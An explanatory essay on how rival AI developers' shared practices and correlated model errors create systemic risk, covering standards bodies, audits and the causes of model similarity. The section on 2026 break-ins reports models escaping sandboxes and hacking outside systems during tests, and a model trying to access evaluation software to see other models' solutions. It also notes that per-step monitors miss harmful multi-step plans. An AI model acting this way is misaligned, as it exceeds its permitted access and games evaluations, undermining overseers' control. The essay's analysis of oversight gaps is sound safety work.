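# Competing AI Developers' Shared Practices and Correlated Model Errors as a Systemic Risk

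## What is the worry about rival AI developers becoming alike?

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable artificial intelligence models. Their main products are large language models, programs that learn from very large collections of text and then answer questions, write software and carry out tasks. The companies compete hard for customers and investors, but they are becoming alike in some ways: they run similar safety tests, train their models by similar methods, and sell models that often give similar answers. A practice that every developer follows can bring the most careless of them up to a decent standard, but it can also put the same mistake into every product at once or protect the largest companies from new competitors.

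Convergence means that competing developers' practices, or their models' behaviour, become more alike, whether or not anyone agreed to it. A shared practice is a standard, test, training method or rule of conduct that several developers follow. Either kind of convergence can occur without the other. Firms that follow identical safety rules may release models with quite different weaknesses, and models from firms with no documented practices in common may fail on the same questions.

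A blind spot is a fault or danger that a practice or a model fails to detect. Suppose a developer tests whether its model will help write a computer virus, but only in English. The model may still help when asked in Swahili, and the test won't reveal it. If the other developers have adopted the same test, they share the blind spot, and a customer who switches companies gains no protection.

Correlated errors are errors that two or more models make on the same items more often than a stated baseline, which is the rate expected if the models were independent. A baseline is needed because even independent models share some errors by chance. For example, two such models that each get one question in ten wrong will both be wrong on about one in a hundred. Real models share errors well above the usual baselines. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found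 that when two models both miss a multiple-choice question, they pick the same wrong answer far more often than they would by guessing randomly, even when they come from different companies.

Systemic risk generally means the risk that many parts of a system fail together, so that one part cannot compensate for another's failure. The European Union's AI Act defines it differently. Under the definition on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a systemic risk is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or through harm to such things as public health, security and fundamental rights, and it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain. The Act's preamble, available as Mishcon's *Recital 111*, attributes such risks to "particularly high capabilities". The definition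 does not depend on whether models are alike, so one very powerful model with no rival could pose a systemic risk under the Act, while ten modest models that all fail on the same day might not. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act makes systemic risk a flexible yet uncertain legal category.

### Three routes to convergence

The most visible way for rival developers to become alike is to meet and explicitly agree on a common rule. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may do this through the standards body they are planning. OpenAI confirmed the plan in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Outsiders can also bring developers together. King Charles convened a meeting of leading figures from the sector in Scotland, which led to the principles in the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches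 the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026).

AI developers can become alike without meeting. One developer may copy a method that a rival has published, several may buy training data from the same firm, or smaller companies may build their products on the same foundation model (a large general-purpose model that others adapt). Researchers call the last two cases component sharing and suspect that it contributes to algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same model or on models that behave alike. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises the hypothesis that when different organisations adopt the same foundation model, or models with the same training data, one person is more likely to be rejected by all of them. A flaw in a shared component is passed on to the products built with it, and the companies that use the component may not know who else does.

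Developers can become alike without conferring or copying each other, because they face the same pressures and draw on the same materials. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by an OpenAI, an Anthropic and a Google model on 568 questions whose outcomes were already known, and found that the three tended to be wrong on the same questions and in the same direction. Its explanations are conjectures, but none involves an agreement between the companies. All three train on large parts of the public internet, adjust their models with human ratings of the answers, and use the same broad type of neural network. Commercial pressure can also make companies alike, since those in a hurry to release may all drop the same slow and expensive test.

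Competition authorities look mainly at explicit agreements, since antitrust law exists in large part to stop rivals from colluding. But AI models can develop correlated errors whether or not their developers have an agreement. Even if an investigation clears a group of companies of collusion, their models may still share a blind spot.

### Three models and one decision

A small calculation shows why correlated errors matter. Suppose a bank uses three models, each from a different company, to classify payments as fraudulent or not, and each model misclassifies 10% of them.

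If the errors are independent, all three models are wrong together on 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 of payments, or 0.1%. A majority is wrong when exactly two models err, which happens on 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 2.7% of payments, or when all three do, which adds the 0.1%. Voting therefore cuts the bank's error rate from 10% to 2.8%. If the errors are identical, all three models are wrong together on 10% of payments, and the majority is wrong on the same 10%, so voting is no more accurate than using one model.

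Most real cases fall between these two extremes. The middle rows of the table assume that a shared fault causes all three models to err on a fixed portion of payments. On the remaining payments, the models err independently, at a rate that keeps each model's overall error rate at 10%.

| How the errors arise | All three wrong | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.1% | 2.8% |
| Shared fault on 1% of payments | 1.1% | 3.3% |
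| Shared fault on 5% of payments | 5.0% | 5.8% |
| Identically | 10% | 10% |

Every model in the table has the same accuracy, so a tester who examines the models one at a time gets the same score in every row and cannot tell which row applies.

In the table, a shared fault on 1% of payments barely changes the result of a majority vote, but it makes all three models more than ten times as likely to fail at once. The majority column is the relevant one if the models vote as a panel. If they instead form a chain of safety checks, where a single alarm is enough to stop something dangerous, the relevant column is the one for all three failing, and even slight correlation raises that risk considerably.

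Independence is not the best possible case, either. If the three models never erred on the same payment, the majority would never be wrong.

### A precedent from computer security

Security specialists made a version of this argument about operating systems more than twenty years ago. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) cited figures from the research firm IDC showing that by 2002 Microsoft Windows made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States. It argued that this dominance made the whole network fragile. Nearly all computers had the same weaknesses, so a worm, a malicious program that copies itself from machine to machine, could probably infect the next computer the same way it had infected the last.

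Geer and colleagues' central distinction was between redundancy and diversity. A spare generator protects a hospital from a random breakdown, but adding more computers with the same flaw doesn't protect against an attack that can reach them all. That requires computers of a different kind. Geer and colleagues wanted no operating system to exceed half of the installed base in a critical industry or in government, and they also called for common interfaces so that the different systems could work together.

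The report came from an interested party, a trade group that Datamation described as often considered an "adversary" of Microsoft, and one of the authors lost his job over it. Schneier (2010), a co-author, later made a more telling criticism in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*. He still thought monoculture dangerous but found flaws in the argument he had helped to make. Computers that run the same system differ in their firewalls, updates and settings, which is one reason the Storm worm reached at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Diversity also requires money and expertise, and one system that experts have locked down can be safer than two that nobody knows well. Having only two or three suppliers to choose from also helps little. Potatoes in South America come in hundreds of varieties, and by comparison "two is little better than one". That last objection applies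 fairly well to AI, since only a handful of companies work at the frontier.

### Common failure and weaker competition

Windows was one product from one company, so its dominance created both a shared weakness and a lack of competition. Geer and colleagues could reasonably write that "competition policy is entangled with security policy". With AI, the two harms need separate treatment. One is common failure, in which many products go wrong on the same cases. The other is weaker competition, which leaves customers with fewer real alternatives and higher prices or slower improvements, and makes it harder for newcomers to enter the market.

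Developers that compete fiercely can still produce models that fail in the same ways. In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026) set up teams of AI agents in which one wrote computer code and others reviewed it for security, correctness and other qualities. The teams produced fewer security flaws overall, but particular kinds of flaw became more prominent because the reviewers tended to overlook the same things. Mixing models from different developers did not solve the problem, because models from different families often missed the same flaws. The models came from four competitors, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Nvidia. Anyone can download all of these models, so the experiment does not directly show how a mixture of OpenAI's and Anthropic's closed models would behave.

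Competition can also weaken without models becoming more alike. Suppose the leading companies agree to delay their next releases by six months, or persuade a government to require a certificate that costs millions to obtain. Their models may stay as different as before and gain no new shared fault, but customers would have less choice and a start-up might give up. Critics suspect something similar in the industry's recent enthusiasm for common rules. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the large developers' request for an exemption from antitrust law "a ruse". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described how the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's AI laboratory had each come to favour some regulation of the most powerful models. Smaller rivals would have to hire the lawyers and security teams that, as the article pointed out, these companies already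 have.

Reduced competition and correlated errors also call for different remedies. If a regulator blocks an agreement between two companies, competition may recover, but their models' errors may remain correlated because the models still learned from the same internet. Customers may reduce common failures by insisting on models with different training data, without changing any company's market share.

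### The case for common practices

Competition also does harm when companies compete by spending less on safety. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes a race to the bottom as a collective action problem in which each company gains speed by spending less on responsible development, and all of them end up with less safety than they would have preferred. A price war has the same structure but benefits the public, whereas part of the harm from underspending on safety falls on the public, as with pollution. A common minimum standard removes the advantage of cutting corners, and on this view the rule is meant to reduce some of the rivalry.

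Many people inside the industry now describe their position in these terms. In a statement that appears in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has also warned of a commercial race to the bottom. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts the warning but objects to letting the industry police itself, and notes that Anthropic is currently ahead. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) reports a similar division among scholars, whose papers largely agree that competition undermines safety precautions and disagree mainly about whether anyone can make cooperation credible and enforceable.

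Common standards also have a practical argument in their favor, and it may be the better one. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. If so, the more common problem today is that some developers neglect precautions that work, which shared practices would directly address. As more developers follow the same standard, however, gaps in that standard become a more serious problem than neglect.

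Models may agree only because they are right. Two independent models that each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly will agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). At 99% accuracy, they will agree on 98%. Models can also make the same mistakes because some questions are hard for all of them. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) found that much of the apparent excess agreement between models disappears once the baseline allows for some questions being harder than others, though they warn that such a baseline can also hide real dependence. The cause matters less to the bank with three models, because the vote does not help if the models fail together, whether they learned from the same data or the payments were hard to judge.

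Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, go further and conclude that monoculture is "less problematic than its critics have supposed". They do not think an analogy with farming settles the matter, and they question the comparison with independent decision-makers. Human recruiters share prejudices, and different algorithms are trained on overlapping data, so a world of many deciders would not achieve the 0.1% in the first row of the table. A single algorithm may also make discrimination easier to find and correct, because every outcome can be traced to one ranking. Their main example is hiring, where the number of jobs is roughly fixed and each is filled whatever method employers use. Safety checks have no such fixed total, so more of a danger gets through if every developer's test misses it. They concede that diverse algorithms can bring more information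 to a decision than a single one of equal quality, unless someone pools the diverse algorithms' information, which they doubt is practical.

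## Can practices that developers share entrench a blind spot?

A shared practice entrenches a blind spot when it makes a fault it misses harder to find or correct, so that developers keep using the practice even after someone has noticed what it misses. How likely this is depends first on how much developers share, and by the end of 2026 they shared a good deal.

### What the developers have in common

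Many developers publish a frontier safety framework, a document in which a company names the abilities that would worry it in its most advanced ("frontier") models and explains what it would do if they appeared. MLex's *More companies publishing frontier AI safety frameworks, report shows* (2025) reports that at least 12 companies had one by November 2025, and that the number had more than doubled during the year. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lists parts that recur across these documents, including conditions for halting a model's release or development, a timetable for tests, an effort to draw out everything the model can do, and oversight from inside and outside the company. Another common element is an account of how the company intends to update its policy, which works against entrenchment.

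The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also worry about similar dangers, and all cite cyberattacks and biological weapons, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026). A list of dangers can have a blind spot, just as a test can. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, warn that the public would not trust a body that measured only what companies and security agencies fear and ignored jobs, privacy and inequality.

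Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that publishes advice on testing. Its *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* describes the measurement of AI safety as "still relatively immature". Developers therefore have reason to share what they learn, but also to expect that some of today's best practices are wrong.

Testers also share software. In May 2024 the UK government's AI Security Institute released Inspect, a free toolkit for testing models, and it has since published a guide to its methods, announced in *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*. Two teams can write quite different tests with the same toolkit, so sharing it is fairly harmless, though a bug in the toolkit could distort both teams' results.

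Few people outside the companies can test a frontier model properly. Nguyen and colleagues write that the expertise has increasingly moved into private firms, and that outsiders get access at a company's discretion, one release at a time and under a non-disclosure agreement. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for a rapid increase in the number of auditors and for credible oversight of them. Until there are more auditors, several developers may rely on the same few testers, and one small organisation's way of thinking could affect how people judge most of the leading models.

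The developers have also made public promises together. The table sets out four joint arrangements, one of which is still only a plan.

| Arrangement | Companies | What they share | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Founded by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft | Advice on testing and safety | Voluntary |
| Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX | Internal controls, outside audits, review by a board committee | Voluntary, with deadlines |
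| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and others | Ten principles, including human control and honesty | Unclear |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Standards for testing, incident reports and auditors | Undecided |

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic appear in every row. The Dumfries House Principles are the broadest of the four and probably the least likely to make models alike. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* reports that the signatories will build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design", which a company could do in many ways.

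The Joint Commitment is more specific. The companies signed it after a meeting with President Trump, who supplied the phrase "morally binding" but announced no means of enforcement (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In December they accepted deadlines (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form a team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

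Developers' practices still differ. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, relies on a chain of command that ranks instructions from OpenAI, businesses that build on its models and users. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models has some firm prohibitions, but it mostly explains the company's reasons and asks the model to use judgement. Either approach may work in a case where the other fails.

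In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models and published the results. Because they cooperated without adopting a common test, each company's models were tested on questions that its own staff had not written, which is one of the better ways to find a blind spot.

The companies also disagree about who should have final authority over releases. Axios reports that Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, wants a federal agency with the power from the outset to block a release, whereas Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind would start with an industry-funded body and voluntary tests.

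### The plan for a Standards Authority

Hassabis made his proposal on 14 July 2026 in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. The brokers pay for FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it.

Under the proposal, the new body would choose a set of benchmarks, or standard scored tests. Any model that scored above a set threshold would count as frontier, and its developer would submit it for review up to 30 days before release. Reviewers would look for dangerous skills in cyberattack and biology, attempts to get around safety measures, and signs of deception. Developers would take part voluntarily at first. Once the review had been shown to work, frontier models would have to pass it before they could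 be deployed in the United States, while models below the threshold would stay exempt. The industry would provide most of the funding, but the board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to download.

Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the body at work within months, ideally "before year-end" (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Support came quickly. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, counted Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella among the backers, while Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman both called the idea thoughtful. Even David Sacks, a former White House adviser who had generally opposed AI regulation, preferred it to direct government control. The White House was considering a version under the SEC.

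That version stalled. In *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of reporting by the technology news site The Information, 李 attributes the delay to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before it took further action.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google began discussing a safety standards body before 12 September, when Amodei publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed on 15 September that the talks had been going on for several weeks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The head of the Canadian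 developer Cohere accused the American companies of forming a "cartel", which is a matter of competition law.

By late September the plan was provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and had no government supervisor. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the authority's rules would cover how developers test a model before release, what they disclose about safety incidents and who may work as an outside auditor. 李 adds that it would specify how developers should carry out their existing promises. The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this testing, but some members of the group doubted that it had the resources for increasingly complex tests.

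The group also had not settled who would belong. 李 reports that Meta and many open-source developers would probably fall outside the first round of assessments, though the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry feared that these developers would have little say in rules they might later have to follow. Their absence matters for fairness and also for the risk of a blind spot. Developers who publish their models see them altered and misused in ways that a company with a closed product may not, and a committee without them could overlook those cases.

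The list of possible scientific advisers shows how small the field is. It included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises the Commerce Department's centre. Both have the relevant expertise, and 李 notes that the group had not yet formally approached some of the people on its lists. But an authority that draws its advisers from the organisations that already test the models may certify auditors who think the way those organisations do.

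When the plan became public, the three companies hoped to launch the authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and its enforcement powers had not yet been defined. Under the White House deadlines, the six signatories of the Joint Commitment must hire their auditors by 31 December, quite possibly before the authority meant to certify auditors starts work.

Losing the government supervisor matters more for entrenchment than the delay does. The SEC approves FINRA's rules and can amend them, so an outsider can force a change even if the brokers are content with a bad rule. In the September version of the plan, the companies that wrote a bad rule would also decide whether to replace it.

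### How a standard could entrench an error

AI safety standards are too new to have a record of entrenched errors, so the argument depends on a chain of steps, some better supported than others. Suppose, for example, that the authority adopts a test for deception in which reviewers read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but that some models can mislead people without writing anything suspicious.

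When a test becomes a target, developers adjust a model until it passes, and the adjustment may remove the deception itself or only the words that reviewers look for. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people rely on it for control. One reason to expect this problem in AI is that benchmarks saturate, as Nguyen and colleagues note, which means that models score too highly for the scores to distinguish between them. Hassabis also expects the problem, and proposes that the body replace benchmarks that are no longer useful, perhaps every quarter at first, and eventually write tests that developers cannot see in advance. This is meant to prevent overfitting (training a model so closely to a test that it does well on that test and little else).

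Suppose a model has 100 faults and a test finds 80% of them. The developer fixes those 80 and the model passes, but running the test again will find none of the remaining 20. A second test that also finds 80% of faults, with misses unrelated to the first test's, would find 16 of the 20 and leave 4.

Now suppose that five developers' models all have the same 100 faults, and that each test misses 20% of them. If each developer designs its own test and shares its findings, the expected number of faults that nobody finds is 100 × 0.2⁵, or about 0.03. If all five run the same test, 20 faults remain even if they share all their results. Real tests are never this independent, so the advantage of using different tests is smaller in practice. Developers who cooperate by sharing findings can still remove more faults, but if they also share the test, the faults it cannot detect stay in all their models.

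Alternatives to the common test then lose money and staff. In the invented example, a small laboratory has a method that examines a model's internal workings instead of its written reasoning. Developers need the authority's certificate but not the laboratory's, so the laboratory's funders gradually leave and its researchers take jobs elsewhere. This is possible because skilled testers are scarce and no outsider can test an unreleased model without the developer's consent, but whether it would happen is conjecture. The authority could have the opposite effect if it paid for new methods, and Hassabis wants it to encourage outside auditors who would help develop new tests.

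Managers may then substitute compliance for safety when they decide whether a model is ready, because it is easier to tell whether a model has passed than whether it is safe. Finance offers some evidence of this. Kahn quotes Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, who thinks some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine of several million dollars than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk brokerages as restricted, but it labelled none in the first year. SLCG, a consultancy that advises law firms in securities cases, found at least 13 that it thought deserved the label.

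The fault in these examples is lenient enforcement, which differs from a test that looks for the wrong thing. But they do show that a supervised firm can meet its paperwork requirements while its customers remain at risk. The White House deadlines could allow something similar, because a company meets the December deadline by hiring an auditor and, as Stan points out, there is no deadline for the auditor to finish.

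Finally, shared practices make it harder for one developer to change alone. Suppose a developer learns that the deception test is faulty and wants to use a better one. It must still run the old test to get its certificate, so the new test is extra work. If it publishes what the new test finds, its model will look worse than rivals' models that were never given that test. Customers also can't compare its results with any other developer's. Each of these disadvantages is plausible, but nobody has measured them in AI.

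Foreign governments could make a flawed American standard more harmful by adopting it. Kahn compares the proposed body with the US Food and Drug Administration, whose decisions many other countries' drug regulators rely on, and suggests that a strict enough American standard could become the world's standard in practice. Other countries would then be much less likely to catch an American mistake. Nguyen and colleagues are less sure that other governments would adopt the standard, since allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo may not want an American body funded by the industry to set their rules. Their reluctance might be useful, because a second regulator with its own test could find an error that the first one missed.

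Shared practices don't always entrench a blind spot. If a single authority sets the common test, learns of an error and wants to correct it, it can change everyone's test on the same day, whereas ten companies with ten private tests would each need persuading. A lot therefore depends on whether the people who run the common test hear about errors from someone who gains by finding them.

### Credit ratings before 2008

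Credit ratings are the best-known case of a shared measure that failed all its users at once. Rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, and the borrower usually pays for the grade. Nguyen and colleagues call this "issuer-pays" model the closest analogy to AI companies funding their own evaluators, and note that it damaged public trust during the 2008 financial crisis.

The history follows the steps above fairly closely. Three agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch, issued most of the ratings. Regulators in many countries let banks set aside less capital against highly rated securities, so a high rating was worth money whether or not it was accurate. The banks that bundled home loans into securities knew roughly how the agencies' models worked, and they adjusted the mix of loans so that as much of each bundle as possible earned the top rating. Many investors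 bought the securities because of their ratings and did little analysis of their own.

The agencies' models also shared a blind spot. They treated a nationwide fall in US house prices as very unlikely, and so underestimated how many borrowers might default together. When prices fell, top-rated securities held by banks around the world lost much of their value.

Changing course required an act of Congress, the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act, which told federal agencies to remove references to credit ratings from their rules. Yet the same three rating agencies still dominate the market, and borrowers still pay them. This is the best available evidence for the last step in the chain, because the practice continued after its faults had become very public.

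The rating agencies competed with one another and still made the same mistake, so having several certified AI auditors will not by itself provide several independent opinions. Competition may even have made the ratings worse, since borrowers could choose the agency likely to be most generous. The Joint Commitment requires each AI company to hire an auditor, and a company that picks its own auditor is in much the same position as those borrowers.

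The comparison has limits. Banks and investors earned more by trusting a generous grade, so some of them had little reason to question it, and greed explains part of what looks like a shared blind spot. The agencies also graded only the chance of repayment, and people could eventually see whether borrowers repaid. A model that passes a test for deception and then deceives people may never be caught, so errors in AI standards are potentially harder to correct than errors in ratings.

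According to Nguyen and colleagues, FINRA has a safeguard that the rating agencies lacked, because its public governors must outnumber those from the industry. Critics worry about what they call composition drift, in which the public members' own conflicts of interest change over time and the board's priorities change with them.

### The break-ins of 2026

Several recent accidents seem at first to show a shared blind spot that has already done damage. 李 recounts that during a security test, a group of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. In 2026, models from Anthropic, Meta and Google also entered real companies' systems during security tests. All four companies may have trusted the same kind of barrier to keep a model inside its test.

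What is known about OpenAI points mostly to a failure inside one company. Duball summarises a *New York Times* report that some OpenAI staff had raised security concerns months before the Hugging Face break-in and that the company ignored them. According to emails the newspaper saw, executives had asked for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. Haste is enough to explain this failure without a faulty shared standard, and a stricter shared rule might have prevented it.

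Another OpenAI case comes closer to a true blind spot. Kahn describes an unreleased model that OpenAI was testing internally. Its instructions conflicted about where to post the results of an experiment, and one named a public website. The model was in a sandbox, a closed environment that should have kept it off the wider internet, but it spent an hour finding a way out and posted the results. In a separate task, it tried to get into the evaluation software to see solutions that other models had submitted privately. OpenAI concluded that its existing tests had not captured the risks of models that work through many steps over a long time. Monitors that check each step separately can miss a harmful plan if every step looks innocent on its own.

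If other developers also checked their models one step at a time, they had the same blind spot. This is plausible because the developers' published frameworks are similar. But the frameworks are statements of policy, and two companies that both promise to test before release can build very different tests.

The resemblance between the four companies' accidents also doesn't settle whether they had a common cause. One contractor might have prepared several of the tests, or the companies might have copied a single design. Each company may also have made its own mistake, since a realistic test of hacking skill needs realistic surroundings, and anyone who builds them can accidentally leave something unsecured. Telling these explanations apart would require evidence about who built each environment and from what plan. Without it, we know that the companies were vulnerable to the same kind of accident,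 but little about whether shared practices made them so.

Even a common supplier would not prove entrenchment, because a practice is entrenched only if developers keep it after discovering that it is faulty. OpenAI responded to the sandbox case by pausing its use of the model, developing new safeguards and recommending that an agent's behaviour be monitored across a whole task, which is evidence against entrenchment. It would be a sign of entrenchment if developers kept relying on the old step-by-step checks because a standard still required them and gave no credit for alternatives.

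A smaller episode is better evidence that similar safety practices can fail together. Kahn's newsletter links to a report that Hugging Face had turned to a Chinese model to fight off an autonomous cyberattack because the safeguards on American models got in the way of its defence. Safeguards that block help with hacking will sometimes block a defender, and if this happens with all the leading American products, switching from one to another doesn't help. Hugging Face got around the problem because a model with different safeguards existed. This is one company's account of one emergency, but it shows that variety can help when a rule has an unforeseen side effect.

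### What common rules offer in return

Developers who want common standards have a good answer to much of this concern. A test that misses 20% of faults is far better than no test, and a company in a hurry may run none unless its rivals must run one too. *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic make this case in Europe, arguing that evolving industry practices, developed alongside government oversight, could prevent a race to the bottom. The account of haste at OpenAI supports their argument.

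The argument is strongest for precautions whose value nobody disputes. A rule that staff must check the barriers around a dangerous test, or that a safety team must have the power to stop one, is unlikely to entrench an important error. The argument is weaker for tests of deception or of a model's hidden aims, because researchers still disagree about what to measure. A single list of requirements can easily include both kinds of requirement.

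Common rules also make results comparable. If one developer reports that its model refused 95% of dangerous requests and another reports 90%, the figures are hard to compare unless both used similar requests. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a scale of assurance levels so that readers know which conclusions an audit can support. It recommends the lowest level as a baseline for frontier AI generally and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Such a scale standardises the strength of the conclusion and can leave auditors free to choose how they reach it. Nguyen and colleagues want shared testing equipment so that different evaluators' results are comparable, but would not let the industry fund the people who define "safe".

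Established industries offer another check. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares AI companies' frameworks with international risk management standards and identifies where they agree and where they diverge. The divergences deserve attention because people who manage other kinds of risk did not learn their habits from AI developers, so they may notice an omission that every AI company now considers normal.

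The third benefit is that developers can learn from one another's accidents. Lehane cited the airlines, which have long helped one another on safety, as a precedent for the talks between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The planned authority's rules for reporting incidents could help AI developers share lessons in the same way. Some lessons have already spread. The Joint Commitment, which six companies signed in the same year as the break-ins, includes a promise to give oversight staff enough power to stop models from hacking into other systems. It does not specify a method, so the companies could learn from the same accidents and still build different defences.

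The authority could correct errors or entrench them, depending on details that its founders had not made public by late September. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who now leads research at the safety organisation LawZero, wants independent auditors to check whether companies have met the standards, and a clear timetable for making the system compulsory. A compulsory system would cover the careless developers whom a voluntary one misses. It would also make a mistake in the standard more harmful, because no company could abandon the faulty test. Nguyen and colleagues propose that the body admit from the start that its early evaluations deserve only provisional confidence, and that its charter require it to revise its methods. They also want it to certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring, because a certificate based on testing one model at a single point in time soon goes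 out of date.

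## Why do rival companies' models behave alike?

Developers build a large language model in stages, and rivals' models can become alike at any of them. In pretraining, the developer trains a network to predict each next word in a vast amount of text. This produces a base model, which can continue a passage but doesn't reliably answer questions. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the base model on example questions and answers until it behaves like an assistant. The developer then trains the model further by rewarding answers that people or other models rate highly and, in subjects such as mathematics, answers that pass a program's check.

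The table lists the suspected causes of similarity in roughly the order in which they act. Several can operate at once.

| Suspected cause | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Overlapping web text | Correlated with similarity; outsiders can't check how far closed models' training data overlap |
| Same architecture | Not necessary for similarity, at least in small models |
| Same training objective | Produces similarity in theory; no experiment isolates it |
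| Training on another model's outputs | Demonstrated by experiment; unconfirmed for most commercial models |
| Similar human preferences | Reduces variety within a model; effect between rivals uncertain |
| Tuning to the same benchmarks | Plausible; no experiment isolates it |

### Overlapping text from the web

Two models that learn from the same pages can pick up the same facts and mistakes. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, suggest that many leading models draw on overlapping collections such as Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They don't test this, and outsiders mostly can't test it either. According to *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025), developers' earlier papers indicate that Llama, Gemini, Claude and the GPT models all learned from scraped web text, but in more recent papers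 developers withhold what the training data contained, possibly because of copyright lawsuits.

Researchers look for signs in the models' answers that they were trained on the same text. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) put the same questions about 300 writing systems to four competing companies' models. All four attributed certain features to scripts too often or too rarely, and their errors were almost the same in direction and size. The paper infers that the models were trained on the same unbalanced sources. That is a reasonable guess, but the paper compared only finished models, so later stages of training could also have contributed.

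*The Oracle's Fingerprint* offers weak evidence that some shared errors come from human writing. On questions resolved before ChatGPT's release, human forecasters' errors varied by topic much as the models' did, with a correlation of 0.87. But the correlation covers only five topics, and it was −0.28 for questions resolved later.

The answer that models favour is often not the most common word, so if shared text makes them behave alike, word frequency alone doesn't explain how. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked 105 models for one-word answers to 96 prompts such as "Name a tree", to which 95% of the answers were "oak". For only 14 of the 96 prompts, the models' favourite answer was also the most common English word among the answers given. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", for example, but "carrot" made up 92% of the vegetables named and "potato" less than 1%.

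### Architecture and objective

Nearly all leading models use the same type of network, the transformer. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) trained six transformers and six each of two other types of network, Mamba and RWKV. The networks had different random starting points but saw the same text in the same order. From the 80th training step onwards, the models' log probabilities for words had a correlation of at least 0.93, even between different types of network. Adopting a new architecture might therefore do little to make a company's model behave differently from its rivals' models. However, these networks were far smaller than commercial models, and the experiment compared word predictions rather than answers to questions.

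The networks also shared an objective, and a little mathematics shows why that matters. Suppose that after a certain phrase, the next word is w in a fraction p(w) of the training text, and that the model gives w the probability q(w). Training tries to minimise the model's average loss,

−Σ p(w) log q(w),

which is lowest when q(w) = p(w) for every word. Two models that learned the same text perfectly would therefore give identical probabilities, whatever their architecture. Real models fall short of this, but the objective pushes them towards the same target.

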